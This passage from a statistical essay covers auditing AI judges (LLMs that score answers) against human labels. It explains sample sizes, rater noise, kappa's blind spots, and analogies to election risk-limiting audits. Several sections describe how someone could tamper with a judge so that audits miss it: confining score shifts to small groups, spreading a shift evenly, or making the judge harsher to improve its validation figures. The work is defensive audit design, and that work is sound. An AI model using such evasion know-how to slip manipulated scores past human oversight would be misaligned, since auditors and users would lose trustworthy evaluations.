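The conclusion changes if new items are expensive, for instance because an expert has to prepare each one. With the variances of the running example, two ratings per item become a better use of money once preparing an item costs about 2.1 times as much as rating it once. An auditor whose judge has already scored 100,000 answers has no preparation cost.

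*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. Studies that collected one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than studies that collected two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

Other work recommends many raters per item, but for different measurements. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used rating patterns from five datasets, on topics such as toxicity and offensiveness, to simulate comparisons between a model that answered as people do and one that departed from them by a set amount. On every dataset, at least one metric distinguished the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items are generally better for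 measuring agreement with the majority vote, while more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports cases where as many as 100 responses per item were worthwhile.

These results are consistent with the table. A metric that compares distributions of opinion needs many ratings per item, because a single rating gives little information about the distribution. For the average D, ratings only have to be correct on average for each item, since their errors cancel across the sample.

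Second ratings are still useful in an audit because they allow an estimate of σ_rater², which single ratings cannot provide. The estimate is half the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item, and with 50 such items it is typically off by about 20%.

Additional human ratings also help to check a suspect item. Suppose an otherwise unbiased judge scores one answer two points above its human label. If the errors are roughly normal, we should expect only 51% of that gap, or about one point, to be the judge's error, because gaps large enough to investigate tend to include an unlucky human rating. The average of five fresh ratings would have a standard error of 0.31 points, compared with 0.7 for one rating. That average should exclude the original label, since its error is part of the reason for the check.

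Sunkavalli's analysis shows how much this kind of selection can matter. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But an essay is more likely to be in the weakest fifth if its grader was too harsh, so some of the pattern would appear even with perfect judges. On ASAP, he therefore sorted essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern persisted on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on another.

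Rechecking can also show that the reference label was wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 26 items on which two judges had both disagreed with the label. The items came from HaluEval, which tests whether judges can spot invented facts. The reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. In all, the review changed 28 of 240 labels, which raised one judge's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and the other's from 86.7% to 98.3%, reversing their order. On 14 such items from RewardBench, another collection, reviewers confirmed the label on 4, sided with the judges on 5 and could not decide on 5.

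Corrections of this kind are good for repairing labels but risky in a test for bias. If people recheck only the items on which the judge and the label differ, they will miss the mistakes that both share, and the judge will look better than it is. To keep the estimate fair, an auditor should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

### Errors that people share

Extra ratings reduce errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. If people give confident-sounding answers 0.2 points too much on average, a judge that scores those answers correctly will appear to have a bias of −0.2, whether 200 people label the sample or 20,000.

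*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides human labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of each annotator and noise that changes from one session to the next. A difficult item can mislead every annotator, even a careful second reader. The paper's example is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

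When verdicts are pass/fail, errors by human raters can make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose 75% of answers are correct and the judge passes exactly those. If people pass 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, their pass rate is 70%, so the judge seems 5 percentage points too generous. The test would detect this difference 80% of the time with about 306 labels and almost every time with 1,000. The judge does differ from the raters, but a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion that the judge is too generous seem more certain.

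*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for cases in which the human error rates are known. Let x be the share of all answers that are correct and pass the judge, and y the share that are wrong and pass. In the example, both the judge and people pass 67.5% of answers, while the judge passes and people fail another 7.5%. The human error rates then give two equations:

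0.9x + 0.1y = 0.675

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.075

The solution is x = 0.75 and y = 0, so the judge passes all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The equations have a unique solution as long as people are more likely to pass one kind of answer than the other. But the method assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to people's, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. If both pass the same fluent mistakes, the correction will be wrong. The human error rates must also come from outside the sample, for example from answers that specialists have verified.

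### Items with more than one defensible label

Sometimes people disagree because the question has no single right answer. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed little on similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet each annotator rated the same pairs consistently when they came back much later in reversed order, and 46 of 48 checks with identical responses received the top score. Much of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences in how people understood similarity, which more careful rating would not remove.

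Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They say ratings can vary because raters interpret the item differently, make mistakes, or find several answers reasonable but have to choose one. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic has to tick one box, and the data look the same as if the rater had been sure. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, you cannot tell from forced choices how many of them found both answers reasonable, unless the form lets them say so.

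A bias test can flag a judge that differs from people only in how it settles borderline cases. If 20% of answers could reasonably pass or fail, people fail 70% of those, and the judge passes all of them, then the judge's bias is +14 percentage points, assuming everyone agrees on the other 80%. About 50 labels are enough to detect that bias, even though every verdict the judge gave is defensible. The result is still useful if the judge's pass rate is supposed to match the one human graders would give. Someone could also manipulate the pass rate by changing only how the judge treats borderline cases, and a reviewer who checked the verdicts one by one would find nothing clearly wrong.

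In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, using one rating to decide whether to allow or suppress an item gave a different result from using the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. But a form with an explicit "maybe" option did as well with one rating per item as an ambiguous form without that option did with three. An audit could therefore spend less by clarifying its instructions instead of collecting more labels.

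The case study used Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity ratings. The ratings do not show how often people who declined to call a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. If they never would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decisions as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If they would have 40% of the time, the figures were 42% and 100%, so the human data alone were not enough to determine which judge was better.

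### Labels that are not independent

The standard error formula assumes that each label adds independent information. This is true when an auditor draws 200 answers at random from all 100,000, but not when the auditor draws 20 prompts and labels ten answers to each, because a judge that misreads a prompt will probably misjudge several of the answers to that prompt in the same way.

If the D values of two answers to the same prompt have correlation r, and each prompt has m labelled answers, the variance of the average D grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, which statisticians call the design effect. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 200 labels are then equivalent to 200/3.7, or about 54, independent ones, and the minimum detectable shift rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

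An analyst who ignored the correlation between answers to the same prompt and used the ordinary threshold would get a false alarm in about 31% of samples instead of 5%. Averaging D within each prompt and running the test on the 20 averages corrects this. Adding more answers to the same prompts would help very little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 67 independent labels. Labelling two answers to each of 100 prompts would be equivalent to 154.

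Labels from the same rater can also be correlated. Suppose raters differ in overall leniency with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.49 rater variance. The minimum detectable shift relative to raters in general is then about 0.34 points if four people label 50 answers each, and 0.23 if 20 people label ten each. Training reduces differences in leniency. The two trained raters in each ASAP set differed in average leniency by at most 1% of the scale, or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

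### Comparison with a stored earlier judge

Most of these difficulties disappear if the only question is whether the judge has changed. Let a stored earlier version and the current version score the same items. For each item,

(new − human) − (old − human) = new − old

The human label cancels out of the comparison between the two versions of the judge, and so do the rater's noise, any error that people share, and any doubt about which label is right. Errors that both versions make alike also cancel. This is why the human labels did not affect the size of the changes on Li's fixed collection, and why an auditor can find a change without human labels.

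The change in score between two versions of a judge usually varies much less across essays than the judge's difference from people, whose standard deviation is σ_D. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions, averaging three runs for each score, and found a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points for the change from old to new, against 153 to 180 for the difference from people. Rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four largest changes, which ranged from 45 to 133 points, at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. With human labels it would take about 550, even if the old version's bias were known exactly.

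Repeated runs help here, though they hardly helped in the comparison with people. In the running example, each version has a run-to-run variance of 0.07, so randomness adds 0.14 to the variance of the difference between new and old scores. If real differences in how the versions treat particular items add another 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.4, and 200 rescored answers can reveal a shift of 0.08 points. With five runs of each version, they can reveal a shift of 0.04. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that comparing models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when randomness in the answers outweighs the variation between questions.

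Rescoring is also cheap. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 calls, and at that rate 1,000 answers would cost about $4.

Telling whether a change is for the worse still requires people, so errors that people share matter again at this step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, the judge became 45 points more lenient, and its bias shrank from −101 to −56. The move to Sonnet 4.6 made the judge 133 points harsher, and its bias grew to −189.

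The method also requires a stored copy of the judge that hasn't been manipulated. If someone tampered with the judge before the copy was made, both versions contain the manipulation and the difference is zero. If the same person can alter both, agreement between them doesn't show that the judge is unaltered, so someone else should control the copy, or at least its recorded scores.

A provider can change or withdraw the model behind a name in its catalogue, so knowing the name doesn't guarantee access to the same model later. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through his study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model and all 12 of his routine test essays came back with refusals. He still had its scores for the Portuguese essays, so he could compare it with its successor on those, but he could not have it score the English ones.

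## Why agreement rates can hide a bias

Suppose a judge grades each answer pass or fail. On 10% of all answers it passes what people would fail, and on another 10% it fails what people would pass. It agrees with people on 80% of answers, and its bias is zero because the two kinds of error cancel. Then someone edits the grading instructions to make the judge more lenient. False passes rise to 15% and false fails drop to 5%. The judge still agrees with people on 80% of answers, but its pass rate is now 10 percentage points too high.

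This edit hasn't changed the agreement rate, so no number of labels will reveal it through that rate. But it has moved the average D from 0 to 0.10. The variance of D is now 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19, and the formula for the minimum detectable shift gives about 150 labels. Both calculations can use the same labels, and differ only in that the agreement rate counts every disagreement as 1, while D keeps the sign.

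Agreement can even improve as the bias grows, as it did in the video study when most of the judge's worked examples were accepts.

### What each measure ignores

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It ignores the direction of errors, and it is high whenever one verdict is very common. If people pass 95% of answers and a judge passes a random 95%, they agree on 90.5% of answers, even though the judge's verdicts carry no information about the answers.

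Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance from the two pass rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random judge has a kappa of 0, and a judge that always agrees with people has a kappa of 1. Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. It doesn't change if the judge adds a constant to every score, or stretches or squeezes the scale.

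The table shows these measures for the original judge, the lenient version and an equally harsh version, assuming that people pass 70% of the answers.

| Judge | False passes | False fails | Bias | Agreement | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 0 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| More lenient | 15% | 5% | +10 points | 80% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Harsher | 5% | 15% | −10 points | 80% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

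Kappa and correlation differ between the judges, but not in a way that identifies the bias. The harsher judge scores higher on both than the unbiased one. Its pass rate of 60% lowers the chance agreement from 58% to 54%, so the same 80% agreement gives a higher kappa. Someone who wanted the judge to fail more answers could therefore improve its validation figures by making it harsher. If people passed half the answers, all three judges would have the same kappa, 0.60.

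For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A uniform bias b does lower this measure, but only slightly. With σ_H and σ_J for the spread of the human and judge scores and ρ for their correlation, it equals

2ρσ_Hσ_J / (σ_H² + σ_J² + b²)

In the running example, a uniform shift of 0.2 points lowers weighted kappa from 0.590 to 0.581 and leaves the correlation at 0.60. With 200 labels, weighted kappa has a standard error of about 0.045, which is too large to detect a fall of 0.009. Detecting that fall would take roughly 35,000 labels if the scores are close to normal, while detecting the same shift from the average D takes 197.

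### How much bias a given agreement rate allows

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the worst case for pass/fail verdicts. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of the answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The bias reaches that limit when all the errors go the same way, which requires enough wrong answers to pass or right ones to fail. A judge with 80% agreement could therefore overrate one model by 20 percentage points and underrate another by 20. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 40 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that the judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model.

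Real judges need not be this bad, but some of their errors do depend on which model they are judging. Suppose a judge grades models on questions with two possible answers, and each model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so its ranking of the models is exactly reversed. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-4, which correctly answers 84% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers as the key to grade Claude Sonnet and two fictitious, improved versions of it, and the better versions scored lower.

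High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. In another of their experiments, the judge picked the right answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes didn't depend on which model it was grading.

Dorner and colleagues propose balanced agreement instead. It is (p + q)/2, where p is the share of human passes that the judge also passes and q is the share of human fails that it also fails. A judge that passes everything has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 0.5 however many of the answers are good.

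Balanced agreement solves the problem of common verdicts but not of bias. In the table above, it is 0.76 for the original judge, 0.71 for the lenient one and 0.81 for the harsh one, so the harsh judge again looks best. The reason is clearest when people pass half the answers. Balanced agreement is then (p + q)/2 and the bias is (p − q)/2, so we can infer little about the bias from balanced agreement.

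What balanced agreement does restrict is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If B is the balanced agreement and h is the share of answers that people pass, then

4h(1 − h)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|

For the original judge, this puts ρ² between 0.23 and 0.52, and the actual value is 0.27. Since ρ² determines how many labels a statistical correction can save, balanced agreement helps predict whether a judge is worth using alongside human labels.

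### Why false findings peak at high agreement

Many researchers validate a judge by its agreement with people and then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores. Arawjo used simulations to measure how often this produces a false result. He generated human scores for groups that did not really differ, along with judge scores that had various biases and amounts of noise, and then tested the judge scores for a difference between groups. Any significant difference was therefore a false positive, which should occur in 5% of studies.

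The simulations covered pass/fail verdicts, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. The judge scored 60 to 400 items, with a bias of up to 0.30 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 0.34 points on the five-point scale. Its noise ranged from almost none to enough to obscure the human scores. Each combination of settings had 200 simulated studies. A bias was harmful only if it differed between groups, since a judge that overrates every group equally doesn't distort a comparison between them.

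On the five-point scale, for most measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. These measures included quadratic-weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, which also penalises differences in level. On continuous scores, the risk of a false positive kept rising with the correlation. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Percentage agreement was no safer, because at the same percentage the risk of a false positive could be very low or close to certain.

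An example shows why a better judge would cause more false findings. Suppose we have 200 answers from each of two equally good models, and the judge overrates the first model by 0.3 points. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the running example, and the judge's score is the human score plus the bias and some independent noise.

| Noise | Weighted kappa | Chance of a false finding |
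|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 71% |

The bias is 0.3 points in every row, but noise partly hides it. With more noise, the judge's scores vary more, so the standard error of the difference between the models grows and the same 0.3 points is less statistically significant. The risk falls only at the very top of the scale because this bias limits weighted kappa to 0.98 even with no noise, so a judge above 0.99 must have a smaller bias.

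A larger collection makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 800 answers from each model instead of 200, the noisiest judge in the table would give a false finding 94% of the time.

Tests that corrected the judge scores with a random sample of human labels kept false positives close to 5%. Across the simulated settings with no real difference, the ordinary two-group t-test averaged 15% false positives on raw judge scores, and the corrected version averaged 5%. Arawjo also ran a deliberately hard check with real judges, in which a different LLM scored each group. The t-test on raw scores found a false difference in 57% of runs, and the corrected version did so in 6%.

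### A false finding from a validated judge

Arawjo shows how this can happen in a careful study, using the 860 ELLIPSE essays. He presents them as responses from students in an online course and imagines a researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs between four discussion topics.

The researcher follows the usual advice. Six LLMs from six providers score every response, and the researcher averages their scores. The judges' prompts include expert-graded responses on other topics. On a separate validation set, the averaged scores have a correlation of 0.76 with human scores. Two people then score 30 randomly chosen responses from each topic without knowing the topic, and the average of their scores has a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the LLM average. By a common convention, this counts as "substantial agreement".

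The researcher tests the raw judge scores and finds the false difference between topics described earlier. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, and responses on distance learning score 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes. The trained raters' averages for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.47).

The validation didn't reveal the problem because it combined all the topics into one agreement figure, kappa, which couldn't show that the judge's errors differed by topic. When the researcher instead uses the 120 human labels to correct the test, the p-value rises from 0.00019 to 0.31 and no pair of topics differs significantly.

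To check that this wasn't luck, Arawjo redrew the labelled responses 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judge would usually have passed validation. The false finding from the raw scores would have appeared every time, because it does not depend on which responses people label. The corrected overall test was significant in 5% of draws, and in 3.7% at least one pair of topics also differed significantly. Using the human labels alone also gave a false finding in 3.7% of draws, so the correction's benefit here was to prevent the error the judge had introduced.

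The correction hardly changed the estimated size of the largest difference between topics. It mainly showed how uncertain that estimate was. We should expect this much uncertainty with 30 labels per topic. If σ_D were 0.5 points, that many labels could reliably reveal only differences in bias of at least 0.36 points between two topics. Detecting the actual difference of 0.21 points between the most overrated and most underrated topics would take about 90 labels per topic. The researcher could easily have tested for topic bias, found nothing, and wrongly trusted the raw scores. The corrected test avoids this mistake by including the uncertainty about the bias in its result.

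### What agreement is good for

Agreement sets an upper limit on the overall bias of a pass/fail judge. If the judge and people disagree on 2% of all answers, the bias can't exceed 2 percentage points. But an auditor knows only the agreement in the sample. If a judge matches people on all 30 labelled answers, the disagreement rate in the whole collection could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, and all the errors could go the same way. Arawjo warns that his software would treat such a judge as perfect. He suggests that, until he adds a safeguard, users add two invented items per condition to the labelled set, with one small error in each direction. The calculation then allows for some disagreement without assuming a bias.

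Agreement also helps in planning a sample, because the disagreement rate largely determines the noise. To detect a bias of 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 620 labels if the judge agrees with people on 80% of answers, and about 306 if it agrees on 90%. Agreement can also help screen out poor judges. In Arawjo's simulations, a kappa of about 0.6 corresponded to his recommended minimum ρ² of 0.4, and a kappa of about 0.43 to his ρ² cut-off of 0.2.

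Agreement can reveal changes that the average D does not. Suppose false passes and false fails both rise from 10% to 15%. The bias stays at zero, so the average D can't reveal the change, however many labels the auditor collects. But agreement falls from 80% to 70%, and an auditor who knows the earlier rate can detect that with about 137 labels. If the auditor reports false passes and false fails separately, readers can check both agreement and bias.

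## Corruption confined to a small share of the items

Changing only some of the scores moves the average less than changing all of them by the same amount. If a share p of the items gain δ points and the rest don't change, the average D rises by p × δ. In the running example, adding half a point to 5,000 of the 100,000 answers (5%) raises the average by only 0.025 points.

To find how many labels a test of the average needs, we can put pδ in place of the bias in the formula for the minimum detectable shift and solve for n:

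n = (2.8 × σ_D / pδ)² = 7.85 × σ_D² / (p²δ²)

With a σ_D of 1, this gives about 12,560 labels, 400 times as many as would be needed if every answer had gained half a point. In the running example the number is closer to 11,200, because a sample that large covers a ninth of the collection. With 200 labels, the test would raise an alarm on about 6% of samples, compared with 5% for an untouched judge.

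An auditor who suspects a particular group before seeing any labels can do much better. Suppose the 5,000 answers are the ones about medicine. A random sample of n answers contains about pn medical ones, and the average D among those moves by the full half point. The test now needs pn, rather than n, to be large enough:

n = 7.85 × σ_D² / (pδ²)

That is about 630 labels, of which only the 31 or so medical ones help detect the shift. If the auditor labels only medical answers, 31 labels are enough, and p drops out of the formula. The next table gives the number of labels needed to detect a half-point shift in each of these ways, for a very large collection.

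| Share of items changed | Test of the overall average | Test of a group named in advance | Labels drawn only from that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 20% | 785 | 157 | 31 |
| 10% | 3,140 | 314 | 31 |
| 5% | 12,560 | 628 | 31 |
| 1% | 314,000 | 3,140 | 31 |

When the corrupted group is half as large, a test of the average over all items needs four times as many labels, and a test of the named group needs twice as many.

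If 10% of the answers are about medicine and gain half a point, a test of the average with a fixed budget of 200 labels detects the change 11% of the time. About 20 of the labels are medical, and a test on those alone detects it about 61% of the time. If all 200 labels were medical, the test would almost always detect it, but the auditor would learn nothing about the 90,000 answers on other subjects.

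A test on one group measures the total bias in that group, so a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too high will look biased on medicine too. To check whether the bias is different on medicine, the auditor can compare the average D in the group with the average D elsewhere. This needs few extra labels when the group is small, because the rest of the sample already supplies plenty. For a 5% group, the requirement rises from about 630 labels to 660. For either test, the auditor has to choose the group before looking at the labels. Searching for a group not chosen in advance requires stricter thresholds.

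A manipulator who wants to raise the overall average by 0.1 points could add 0.1 to every answer or 2 points to 5% of them. Under these formulas, a test of the average needs 785 labels to detect the first change and about 930 to detect the second, because the large changes add some noise. But if the auditor correctly guesses which 5% were changed, about 40 random labels will usually reveal the second change. Spreading the change across all answers is therefore safer for a manipulator who cares about the average. One who only wants certain answers to pass has no reason to change the others, so the average will barely move.

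### Groups that the sample misses

A random sample may include no items from a small group. Each sampled item falls outside a group of share p with probability 1 − p, so all n items fall outside it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 misses a 1% group 37% of the time. In the running example, the 500 answers with the altered phrase make up 0.5% of the items, and the chance that a sample of 200 includes none of them is also 37%. A 95% chance of including at least one item from a 1% group requires 299 labels.

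The same expression tells us what a clean sample rules out. Suppose people label n items and find no errors. If the true error rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 100 labels with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 200 it could be as high as 1.5%, which is 1,500 answers in the running example. The exact version of this formula gave the 9.5% bound for a judge that matched people on all 30 labelled answers.

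The rule only works if people can recognise a corrupted item. They often can when the judge gives pass/fail verdicts on questions with clear answers, but they usually can't when it gives scores from 1 to 5 and σ_D is 1. If the differences follow a normal curve, an untouched judge scores about 2.3% of answers at least two points higher than people do, which is four or five answers in a sample of 200. The sample will contain about one answer with the altered phrase, and its extra two points won't look unusual among those four or five.

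An auditor who knows the phrase needs far fewer labels. For a two-point shift on 0.5% of the answers, the formula for a named group gives about 390 random labels, compared with 78,500 for a test of the average. But 390 is too low because the formula assumes that the sample contains exactly the expected two answers with the phrase, when it will often contain one or none. Allowing for this variation raises the requirement to about 570. If the auditor can search the collection for the phrase and label only those answers, a handful of labels is enough.

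### How ordinary errors hide rare tampering

Suppose someone tampers with a pass/fail judge so that an extra 1% of all its verdicts are wrong. If the judge never made mistakes before, a single wrong verdict proves that something has changed, so the auditor only needs enough labels to have a good chance of finding one. The probability of finding none in n labels is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 20% at 161 labels.

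If the judge already got some verdicts wrong, a few errors in the sample prove nothing, and the auditor has to show that there are more than usual. Let q₀ be the usual error rate and q₁ the rate after tampering. The number of labels needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₁ − q₀)²

| Usual error rate | Rate after tampering | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 161 |
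| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 5% | 6% | 3,930 |
| 10% | 11% | 7,250 |
| 20% | 21% | 12,700 |

The tampering is the same size in every row, but it is harder to detect when the number of ordinary errors varies more from sample to sample. It should add about ten errors to 980 labels. If the usual error rate is 1%, there are about ten ordinary errors, give or take three, so ten more are noticeable. If the usual rate is 10%, there are about 98 ordinary errors, give or take nine, and ten more could easily be chance.

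Even accurate judges make enough mistakes to make a small manipulation hard to detect. The LLMs in the study of sentence pairs disagreed with the human majority on 5 to 6% of pairs, so detecting wrong choices on an extra 1% of pairs would take roughly 4,000 labels.

The table also assumes that the auditor knows the usual error rate exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 14,700 labels for a judge with a usual error rate of 10%.

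The usual error rate also determines how quickly the requirement grows as tampering becomes rarer. If the judge never otherwise errs, halving the tampering from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of labels, from 161 to 322. If the usual rate is 10%, it almost quadruples them, from 7,250 to 28,600. To see why, let d be the ordinary error rate and p the share of verdicts that the tampering adds. The error count per label has a variance of about d + p when both are small, and the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect:

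n ∝ (d + p) / p²

When d is zero, this is 1/p. When d is much larger than p, it is close to d/p².

An auditor can reduce d by counting only the kind of error that the tampering would cause. Suppose a judge's verdicts include 10% false passes and 10% false fails, and someone turns another 1% of all verdicts into false passes. A test of the average D includes the noise from both kinds of error and needs about 16,000 labels. A count of false passes alone needs about 7,250, if the auditor knows the usual false-pass rate.

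If the auditor has a stored copy of the judge from before the tampering, comparing the two versions' scores removes most ordinary errors, so a two-point change to an answer is easy to see. The auditor also doesn't need to sample, because rescoring all 100,000 answers would cost about $420 at the price Sunkavalli paid. People could then check the answers whose scores changed most.

### The same contrast in election audits

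Election officials have a similar problem. Machines count most American ballots, and officials check the result by having people read a random sample of the paper ballots. One such check, the risk-limiting audit, guarantees that if the announced winner did not win, the wrong result will stand with at most a set probability, called the risk limit. The audit continues until it finds enough evidence for the result or people have counted every ballot.

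Election audits use the sample in two main ways. In a ballot-polling audit, people read the sampled ballots and estimate each candidate's share of the vote, without using the machine's reading of individual ballots. In a comparison audit, they check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), the number of ballots needed is proportional to 1/margin² for polling and 1/margin for comparison. The margin is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots.

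In *DiffSum*, Rivest (2018) briefly derives how many ballots a polling audit needs to sample. In a sample of s ballots, the winner should lead by about s × m votes, where m is the margin. Chance variation in the lead grows only as √s, so the audit can stop once the square of the lead exceeds cs, for some constant c. That happens when (sm)² > cs, or s > c/m².

For comparison audits, suppose the reported margin is v but the reported winner actually lost or tied. The machine must then have overstated the lead by at least v votes per ballot. A single misread ballot can overstate it by at most two votes, by counting a vote for the loser as one for the winner. So the machine must have misread at least v/2 of the ballots. If people check n ballots and find no errors, the probability of this under a wrong result is at most (1 − v/2)ⁿ. Setting that equal to the risk limit α gives

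n = ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − v/2)

This is the 3/n rule again, applied to the smallest error rate that could change the winner. *COBRA* (Spertus, 2023) derives the same formula for machine records with no errors, using a test that officials can update after every ballot. For polling, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives an average sample size of about 2 ln(1/α)/m² when the reported result is right. The table uses both formulas with a risk limit of 5%.

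| Margin | Comparison, no errors found | Polling, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 600 |
| 5% | 119 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 598 | 60,000 |

The comparison figures are minimums. Fuller and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,200 ballots for a 1% margin, from a calculator officials can use to plan audits.

In published calculations for ballot polling, the required sample closely follows the inverse square of the margin. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists the sample sizes that give an audit a 90% chance of finishing in one round, based on the 2016 presidential results. With an established polling method, Delaware's 12% margin requires 716 draws and Florida's 1.24% margin requires 65,051. Florida's margin was about a tenth of Delaware's, and its sample is 91 times as large. The paper's newer method needs 20 to 28% fewer draws in the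 states listed, but its samples grow in the same way.

*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) gives sample-size calculations for a contest with 110,000 ballots, a 1.8% margin and a 10% risk limit. A comparison audit could stop after 263 ballots if it found no errors, while a polling audit would need about 14,000.

Comparison needs so few ballots because the machine's record almost always predicts what people will read on the paper. Less precise predictions require more ballots, as Stark (2023) shows in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*. In his example, 20,000 people vote and the margin is 5%. Polling takes about 2,300 ballots and full comparison about 125. If half the ballots have only precinct totals instead of individual records, the audit uses the precinct's average vote as the prediction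 for each of those ballots. It then takes about 800 ballots if every precinct splits 90% to 10%, but about 170 if they split 99% to 1%, because the average is a better prediction.

An AI judge is a much less precise predictor. Comparing the judge with people item by item saves only 30% of the labels in the running example, while full comparison saves about 95% of the ballots in Stark's example.

Election audits also have a counterpart to labelling only a named group. A mayoral contest may appear on a small fraction of a county's ballots, and *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) recommends that Colorado develop a way to sample only the ballots that contain the contest. Suppose the contest is on 5% of the ballots and the winner leads by 10% of those. The margin is then only 0.5% of all the county's ballots, and a comparison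 audit sampling from all of them needs at least 1,197 ballots. If officials can sample only the ballots with that contest, the minimum is 59.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

Voting machines also make errors, but far fewer than AI judges. Spertus notes that machine records usually contain some errors, and that the best test for error-free records performs badly on them. He describes the test as a series of bets that the reported winner really won. Betting the whole stake on each ballot requires the smallest sample when the records are perfect, but the whole stake is lost if the machine counted even one sampled ballot for the winner that people read as a vote for the loser. Smaller bets leave some of the stake after an occasional error but require a larger sample to reach a conclusion.

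Boulder County, Colorado, had this problem in November 2008. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that the county designed its audit to have a large chance of finding at least one error if a result was wrong. The audit found errors in some contests but had no rule for what to do next. To limit the risk with that design, officials would have had to count every ballot in those contests by hand.

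Comparison can still work when errors are fairly common. *RAIRE* (2019) simulated audits of 26 elections with errors on 1 to 5% of ballots. Comparison generally remained more efficient than polling, but in a few cases the planned samples were much too small as error rates approached 5%.

A judge that disagrees with people on 20% of items is well outside this range. An audit of 119 verdicts would contain about 24 disagreements even without tampering. The auditor therefore has to determine whether the errors are more numerous or more one-sided than before, and the required sample size again grows as 1/p².

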